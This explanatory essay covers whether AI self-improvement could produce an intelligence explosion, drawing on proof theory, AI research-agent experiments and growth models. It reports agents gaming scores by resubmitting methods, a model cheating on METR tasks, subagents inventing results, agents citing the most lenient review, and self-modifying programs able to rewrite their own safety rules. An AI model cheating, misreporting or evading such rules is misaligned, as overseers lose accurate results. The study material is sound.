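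Another approach is to give up certainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. If the probabilities are treated as market prices, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

Such a reasoner, called a logical inductor, can form accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. If its probability for a statement is between 60% and 70%, and not too close to either end, it becomes nearly certain that the probability is in that range. The margin it needs at each end and its remaining doubt both shrink towards zero over time. It also trusts its future self. Assuming it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. An agent that reasoned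 only by proof could not, in general, trust itself in this way.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, explains that the inductor has only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. Limited precision also protects it from paradox. An example is the sentence "the inductor's probability for this sentence is below 50%". If the inductor had exact access to its own probability, any value it assigned would conflict with that information. Instead, the probability approaches 50%, and the inductor can't reliably tell which side of 50% the probability is on.

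These guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful estimate of how long that is, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. They also concern the same reasoner after more thought, whereas a self-improving AI might replace itself with a different design. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) come closer to that case. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The theory is unfinished, but Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle for an agent that accepts a small chance of error.

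### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, applies to checking any program, including one's own. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

Suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any given program sorts lists correctly. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then sorts its list by a reliable method. The new program would sort correctly if P finishes, but would never reach the sorting step if P runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Whether a program performs better than the current version also depends on what it computes, so no checker can recognise every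 possible improvement without ever making a mistake.

A checker that may answer "don't know" is not subject to this limit. Programmers can prove that a particular sorting program works, and they have proved much larger software correct, such as the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, by writing it with a proof in mind. A self-improving system could likewise consider only the kinds of change it can verify. It would miss some improvements, but it would accept no bad changes as long as its proof checker and assumptions were sound.

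Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. If a program has finitely many inputs and a fixed time limit, running it on every input can settle any question about its outputs. But this can take far too long. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and at 10¹⁸ tests a second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years. For real software, the time needed for checking is usually a more serious limit than undecidability.

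### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a different barrier, drawing on John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that a machine below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while one above it could build machines at least as complex as itself. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improving AI has a similar "introspection threshold". To sustain recursive self-modification, a system must contain a description of itself and be able to use it to simulate its own operation, evaluate the result and change its code.

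Programs like this are possible. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code, and programmers have long written "quines", programs that print themselves. Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that a system needs an internal self-description if it is finite, receives none of its own code from outside, computes its own changes, and can rewrite any region of itself while leaving the rest alone.

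Real AI systems don't have to satisfy these conditions. A model's code and weights are files on a computer, and an AI agent with permission can read, copy or edit them. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system supplied with its own code needs no internal self-description, but they regard such a system as dependent on external scaffolding. It is dependent in their sense, but relying on a disk is different from relying on a human judge, and reading from a disk doesn't make an evaluator less accurate. A system also doesn't need to be able to rewrite every part of itself to keep improving, since it could revise its training code and data and then train a successor from scratch. The proof also assumes that the system writes out its entire code at each step, but an ordinary program can change one file without reproducing the others.

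The formal condition has little to do with validation. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program with the required architecture can turn itself into any other program through a series of changes. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, so the program can become much worse, and they say the architecture doesn't guarantee improvement. They think current language models have only fragmentary self-knowledge, which they call "quasi-introspection", but they base this on experiments and features of today's networks, not on the theorems.

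One of their results does have a practical use. A program that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite any evaluator or safety rule in that code, so a rule that must never change has to be enforced from somewhere the program cannot write to. The same precaution would protect the evaluator in a self-improving loop.

### Testing instead of proof

None of these theorems gives human reviewers an advantage over AI. People have no method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will finish, and they can't prove that their own reasoning is reliable. They have improved software anyway, mostly by testing it. If the theorems ruled out self-checking by AI, they would also rule out human checking of AI.

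Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's group had already built learning programs that tested changes to their own learning methods, periodically undoing those that hadn't been followed by faster gains in reward. Yampolskiy contrasts systems that search for provable improvements with one that is competent enough in science to engineer and test its own replacement. Zhang and colleagues find that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests changes to its own code on benchmarks.

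Tests leave some risk that a change does harm, and the risk grows with the number of changes. If a new version passes 3,000 independent tests without a serious failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, provided that later cases resemble the tests. If each change to a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing serious damage that the tests miss, the chance that at least one of a thousand changes does such damage is 63%.

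This may not matter much for an ordinary loss of performance, because later tests can reveal the problem and the system can go back to an earlier version. A change in the system's goals could be harder to reverse, especially if the new version resisted correction. A proof would be most valuable for preventing such a change, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accordingly wanted successors to keep their predecessors' goals. An intelligence explosion could happen without such proofs, but it would be more dangerous.

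## How well can AI systems judge their own research today?

AI systems already do useful research with little human help when a program can score the results, but they have done much worse on questions that nobody could score.

### Searches with an automatic score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and builds on the changes that work best. A separate program runs and scores every candidate, so AlphaEvolve doesn't rely on a model to judge its own proposals. People choose the problem and supply the scoring program. AlphaEvolve has improved solutions to mathematical and computing problems. Chen and colleagues count it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure used to develop AI, so it is a small working part of a self-improvement loop.

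The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to its own code. It keeps a branching archive of coding agents, each of which can produce modified versions of itself. It tests new versions on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that determine whether a fix works, and on a second set of programming exercises. During one search, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. People had picked both benchmarks, and parts of the search procedure stayed fixed throughout, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

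The benchmark suits this loop unusually well because an agent that gets better at repairing software should also get better at rewriting its own code. The score therefore roughly measures the skill the agent needs for the next round, and few other fields have such a measure.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has the most reliable evaluators, and OpenAI has used them on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

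About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which takes the figure from the repository. OpenAI warned that some of the other results might contain errors, and some did. It withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

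Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the count includes only manuscripts in which someone has noticed a fault. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, which people still have to evaluate. OpenAI had said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review.

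Checking can be fast when a model can also write the Lean proof. In September, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer checked a different proof from the one mathematicians were reading.

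People remain much slower. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

OpenAI, not the proof checker, decided which results were significant enough to publish, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out. But several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed the questions itself, and OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If they are right, the model already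 helps choose what to investigate, though with mixed results. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics.

### Two research questions without a score

Most tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see what agents would do without one. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had already spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

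The Personas question was about the characters that language models can adopt, including how they are structured and how well developers can control them. The TabPFN question, named after a model that makes predictions from tables, was how to detect when such a model's new data differ in kind from the data it relies on.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments on GPUs (the chips used for most AI work), its own computer and access to the web. The agents had five days, but the researchers added a sixth when the agents handed in drafts that they themselves rated as weak rejects. Each agent could request reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

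The original authors rejected both papers. The Personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The papers failed for reasons other than engineering. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and used hundreds of GPU hours on real experiments. Their first ideas even resembled those the original authors had started with.

But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments, and neither spent half of its $3,000 budget. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, ruled them all out within fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

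Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the review copy never recommended acceptance, and it gave the agents many of the same objections that the human experts later made.

| Paper | Original author's criticism | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits looked hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and gave the method the easiest possible case |
| Personas | A key measure was weak and possibly circular | A fixed list of words might be measuring the topic instead of wordiness |
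| TabPFN | A few failed signals don't show that no signal would work | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The paper made no original positive contribution | The result largely confirmed what people already believed |

The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, though both had the time and money. The reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. Both agents' final reports also cited the verdict of the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, despite harsher reviews from other sources. Harsh reviews provide little supervision if an agent can choose to rely on the most lenient one.

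Kirgis and colleagues think their results suggest that AI research has a generation–verification gap too, since the AI reviewers recognised faults that the agents couldn't fix. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad would require giving them good papers too. Human reviewers are not very consistent either. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

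The agents had trouble judging whether an experiment was worth running or a project worth continuing, but they were much better at catching factual mistakes. The researchers found five cases in which subordinate agents had invented or misreported results, and the main agent had caught all five. When a late experiment seemed to reverse the TabPFN paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

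The team repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, to see whether the choice of model or software explained the failure. This agent did better in that it found real-world data, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, most of it on trying out ideas before it began a larger test of one. It too reported a negative result and made no new contribution.

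Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they have released most of their material so that others can check their judgement. Stronger models have appeared since. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which proved too pessimistic about the agents' engineering.

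It is also uncertain how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. If most progress comes from many small improvements to well-defined scores, as Genewein and colleagues suggest for algorithmic efficiency, agents could speed it up considerably even if they can't write a good conference paper.

### Ten problems with benchmarks

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study partly by Anthropic researchers. The model searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

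For each behaviour, five agents worked side by side for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write it up and use it to train a small model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, calculating for each one

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The program combined these shares as a geometric mean, which favors methods that make similar progress on every benchmark. If a method closed 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and only 4% on a third, its overall score was about 22%, compared with an ordinary average of 35%. If it left any benchmark unimproved, it scored zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

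The agents made progress on all ten behaviours, and the top-scoring method for each also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up when another AI system tested the models in longer conversations, and when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven behaviours for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. But the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck.

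The researchers chose the ten tasks partly because they all had measurable targets. People had selected the behaviours, found and validated the benchmarks, and written the rules. This preparation mattered because the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods. They warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

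Fast feedback also helped. Each test took about half an hour of training. If each had taken a day, the five agents could have finished only ten tests in 48 hours. The researchers worry that some failures will appear only after a model has been working for days. If so, alignment could progress more slowly than capabilities that are quicker to test.

The agents sometimes tried to cheat. The researchers identified 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. Only one attempt reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 also decided which suspected cases were genuine, so the count would exclude any kind of cheating that the model tends to overlook.

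Another of their experiments is closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. An automated audit of all ten behaviours evaluated the results. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. So an AI system with automatic feedback can do part of the work of training a stronger one, at least for faults people have already identified.

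Research inside AI companies includes both kinds of task. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. This figure doesn't measure how often the agents needed a person's judgement. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, people repaired a software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, none of which involved telling the agents whether their conclusions were right.

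### When the score is wrong

Even a benchmark with automatic tests can evaluate solutions poorly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from SWE-bench that people had screened for quality. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them that models had often failed. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, so a high score could partly reflect memory. It later found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark intended to avoid such weaknesses.

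Rejecting correct solutions does harm because it lowers the limit on how many bad ones an evaluator can accept. In the earlier worked example, cutting the share of good proposals accepted from 80% to 40% lowered that limit from nearly 18% of bad proposals to about 9%.

Cheating makes scores even harder to interpret. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, each using a different way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated. Evaluators have no neutral way to score these attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, counting them as failures may understate what it could have done without cheating, and leaving them out changes the mix of tasks. A company comparing its new model with the last one could therefore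 reach different conclusions from the same test runs.

### Do gains in checkable fields carry over?

A *general* intelligence explosion would also have to reach fields without automatic scores, such as literary translation. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised their own literary translations. The revisions improved style, fluency and terminology more than faithfulness to the original, and moved the text towards the model's usual way of writing instead of correcting the draft's errors.

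People who expect rapid general progress don't think AI has to be trained separately in every field. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought describes another route. AI would first automate AI research, where code is easy to test, and then discover a learning algorithm about as efficient as a human's. Such efficiency is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in around 20 hours. AI could then use the algorithm to learn law or drug discovery mostly from synthetic data and simulated environments, and would need only a small amount of human data to confirm that it worked in those fields.

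Simulated environments have built-in rewards, and a system can act in them far faster than in the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and environments, and Davidson expects the market to overcome any shortage.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, thinks a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion even within AI research. Much of what experts know about designing experiments, running huge computing clusters or making chips has never been written down, and other knowledge depends on studies that nobody has done. He suspects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, AI companies would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and learning to use the data would take longer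 still. He thinks such delays could add several years to the process. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects AI to need enormous numbers of examples of experts at work in every field.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers, says the main shortage is human expertise. For instance, to build an environment that teaches models to resist hidden instructions, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, who are in limited supply. He warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

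This disagreement about data is partly about evaluators. An environment needs a rule for deciding which actions to reward, and in many fields only experts can write a good one, but they don't have to judge every attempt. For example, the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner covered ten behaviours, including resistance to hidden instructions. Once people had prepared the benchmarks, agents could test many methods without asking an expert. The human work then grows with the number of fields and how often benchmarks need replacing, and much less with the number of attempts.

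Graded rubrics could extend this approach to work that a program can't test. An expert writes a list of specific criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction, and a model judges each one separately. Chen and colleagues describe research that gives some reason to expect this to help. It suggests that models' unaided corrections are more useful when the models check explicit requirements than when they reconsider open-ended reasoning.

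But a rubric covers only what its author thought to include, and a system may learn to meet its criteria without doing good work. The NeurIPS form in the shadow evaluations was a simple rubric, with separate scores for quality, clarity, significance and originality. The AI reviewers that used it correctly identified many faults, but the agents couldn't tell which ones mattered most.

Direct evidence about transfer is limited and not very encouraging so far. Kirgis and colleagues note that language models still fail some trick questions while topping much more technical benchmarks. They also cite an experiment by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which leading models played 30 games of a complex board game and could keep notes on what they learned, but did not improve. Because the game had clear rules and a clear winner, the models had feedback but failed to learn from it. Davidson could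 reply that today's models lack the efficient learning algorithm that he expects automated research to discover.

Even that algorithm would have to wait for some results. Suppose it could master a task after 20 trials, each depending on the one before. The trials would take 20 minutes in total if each were a one-minute software test, but ten years if each were a six-month medical study. Running trials at the same time would shorten this wherever one didn't depend on another. A simulator could replace some of the medical trials, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against real patients.

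## Could software improvements compound on a fixed stock of chips?

AI research gives faster feedback than medicine, and a software improvement needs no new factory. Software could therefore improve faster and faster on existing chips, as long as each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used a simple economic model to work out under what conditions this would happen.

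Their model begins once AI can do all the work of AI research. They expect that companies could then run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current chips could support at least the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

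This jump in speed happens only once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on two opposing forces. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

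### From r to the speed of progress

The returns to software research, r, measure the balance between these forces. Let A be the efficiency of the software and Q the total amount of research done so far, with both equal to 1 at the start. If A doubles r times whenever Q doubles, then

A = Q^r.

On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. The researchers therefore add cA to Q in each unit of time, where c is a constant. To get the growth rate of Q, divide this by Q, which equals A^(1/r):

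growth rate of Q = cA / A^(1/r) = cA^(1 − 1/r).

A grows r times as fast as Q, so its growth rate also varies as A^(1 − 1/r). The exponent is positive only if r is above one, so growth accelerates only above that threshold. If r is exactly one, growth is exponential.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 89% as long at r = 1.2. If the first doubling takes a month, the tenth takes about eleven days, and all ten together, a gain of about a thousandfold, take just over six months. In this idealised model, infinitely many doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.89), or about nine, months, after which the software would be infinitely efficient.

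At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the tenth takes more than fourteen months, and all ten together, a roughly thousandfold gain, take about four and a half years.

These calculations assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but researchers may duplicate each other's work. The growth model behind most of this research, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, allows for this with a number λ, which is at most one. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. A second number, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In this model r = λ/β, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The threshold is still r = 1, but a low λ makes the acceleration gentler. With r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, and the whole series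 takes about eighteen times as long as the first doubling.

### How high is r?

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT. The computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Efficiency therefore doubles about 1.33 times a year and research effort about 1.24 times, and dividing the first figure by the second gives r = 1.07. If effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative research eventually grows at the same rate, so this ratio can be used in place of the definition of r.

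The efficiency that matters most here is the cost of running AI researchers, which Tadepalli estimates partly from the prices of publicly available models. Other studies mostly use the efficiency of training. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measured research effort in three fields of AI by counting published papers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used an estimate from computer vision, and a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues included computer chess. Tadepalli compares the results:

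| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None listed | 1 to 4 | Several fields of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Efficiency on fixed tasks and growth in staff |

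Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also aren't independent. Davidson and Houlden say their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. Returns vary by field too. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises the study by Erdil and colleagues as finding returns of about 1.25 across several fields, well above the study's figure for chess.

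Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. They therefore also tried a measure of effort that combines OpenAI's staff with its spending on computing power. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending about 3.7-fold. If spending gets two-thirds of the weight, as they suggest, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency improved about threefold. That implies an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from counting papers. But this measure leaves out research outside OpenAI, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r could be higher. They also warn that all their estimates would fall below one under a standard assumption about the computing power used for experiments.

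If r is only slightly above one, progress would accelerate, but too slowly to add much to the initial jump. With λ = 1, progress becomes ten times faster only once A^(1 − 1/r) reaches 10. That requires software to become about 130 times more efficient at r = 1.9, a million times at r = 1.2, and about 10¹⁵ times at r = 1.07, Tadepalli's central value. Forethought estimates that software efficiency can improve by 12 to 13 orders of magnitude, so at r = 1.07 software would reach its limits before progress had become ten times faster.

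Chan and colleagues calculate that if r were higher, staying between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Davidson and Houlden guess that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

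### More researchers or better ones

In the standard model, enough weak researchers are equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

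In his model, an explosion requires returns above one for both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers have to cover more and more tasks. His central estimate of the return to capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency looks like the tighter limit.

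Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past AI development. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations where it is slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it is fastest.

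Tadepalli's capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons and assumes that a system can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling of the time horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. But length may be a poor measure of difficulty in research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do long engineering jobs, yet they abandoned promising ideas after a few weak experiments. An expert might need only minutes to see that an idea deserved a better test. If AI remains unable to make judgements like this, that could hold up research even as time horizons grow, and the returns to capability would be lower than Tadepalli estimates.

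### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

At r = 1.2, efficiency in the idealised model became infinite after nine months. On a graph, the curve rises past every finite level as it approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. He also shows that the asymptote depends on the unrealistic assumption that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next.

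Real improvement happens in rounds that each take time. If a round takes three months, only four fit into a year, and four finite gains can't produce an infinite one, however large the gains become. The same is true for any fixed round length.

An asymptote is possible only if generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AIs do research that keeps doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. But if the doublings took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total time would grow without limit, so only finitely many would fit into any given period.

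Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one. The second condition is surprisingly weak, since the same small improvement in every generation is enough if the generations shorten quickly enough. If they don't, no amount of improvement per generation can produce an asymptote.

Growth can still be faster than exponential without an asymptote, a date by which it would become infinite. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this continued, the system would improve about 310-fold in the first year and about 260,000-fold in the second, but it would never reach an asymptote. In the usual economic formula, where growth depends on a power of A, all growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord argues that growth without an asymptote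 is the default once the model includes generation time.

So improvement can be "runaway", in the sense that its pace keeps rising, without heading for infinity on a particular date. An intelligence explosion needs only this weaker kind of runaway growth, which may last only until the time needed to produce each new generation reaches its minimum. If each round after that improved the system by the same percentage, growth would settle into a very fast exponential, continue long after the acceleration had ended, and level off as the system neared its limits. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

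Ord's argument also makes r a less reliable forecast, because an r above one today might not stay there, and generation time might not keep falling. These models mostly describe growth in the amount of AI labour, and more labour might not make AI more intelligent in every field. Ord doubts that current systems would succeed, even with unlimited computing power, in fields where no algorithm can rate their work, so a software explosion might not reach those fields without better validation.

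### Retraining from scratch

Training might be the main reason generation time stays long, especially if each new architecture has to be trained from scratch. If each training run takes 100 days, a company could fit in only three or four generations a year, however many AI researchers it had.

But better algorithms also make training more efficient. If training became four times as efficient, a developer could halve the length of the run and still train the next model with the equivalent of twice as much computation. If this happened every time, a first run of 100 days would be followed by runs of 50 days, 25 days and so on, and the total would never exceed 200 days. That would be fast enough to meet Ord's first condition, though he expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

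In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note, Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that retraining would slow an explosion without preventing it. In his spreadsheet model, an explosion that begins with 100-day training runs takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the parameters are very extreme. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months.

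These delays are longer than Davidson's theoretical analysis predicts, because that analysis assumes developers gradually shorten their training runs as the explosion approaches. The spreadsheet starts with long runs, which slow progress more. A company that already used short runs when it automated its research would lose less time.

Developers can also train an existing model further instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible way round the delay but think it's unclear how far it can go. Evaluation takes time too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner fear that some faults appear only after a model has worked for several days. If so, a developer that wants to catch them can't finish a generation in a few hours, even if training becomes almost instant.

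### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that an explosion needs a closed loop in which each model makes bigger improvements than the last, without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will mean that none of these conditions hold.

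One source of friction is that useful work becomes harder to divide as the number of agents grows. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people could make good use of thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so ten thousand agents may repeat much of each other's work.

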